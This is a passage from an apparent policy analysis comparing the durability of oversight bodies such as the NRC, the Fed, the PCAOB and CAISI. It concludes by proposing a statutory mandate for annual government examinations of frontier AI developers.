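There are too few cases to say which design usually lasts longer. Four of them (the NRC, the Fed, CAISI and the PCAOB) changed under the same president, who wanted more control over agencies in general, so they are not independent tests. Sarbanes-Oxley is only one mandate, in an industry whose investors value audits. No American law has yet produced a mandatory audit of a frontier developer. It is too early to know whether the recent cuts have made banks or reactors less safe.

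The cases cast doubt on the claim that freedom from yearly budgets protects oversight. The Fed and the PCAOB do not depend on annual funding from Congress, yet both have faced cuts. The cases better support the claim that duties written into law are harder to remove. The Fed's managers changed examiners' priorities with a memo, whereas the first permanent exemption from the Sarbanes-Oxley audits took an act of Congress. However, the SEC later added another exemption on its own.

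Legislators can give state supervision the same advantage by making its duties specific. The law already requires the PCAOB to inspect the largest audit firms every year. Congress could likewise require government examiners to review every frontier developer annually, question its staff and publish a summary. A president could still leave the examiners' posts empty, but the public could see how many reviews had been missed.
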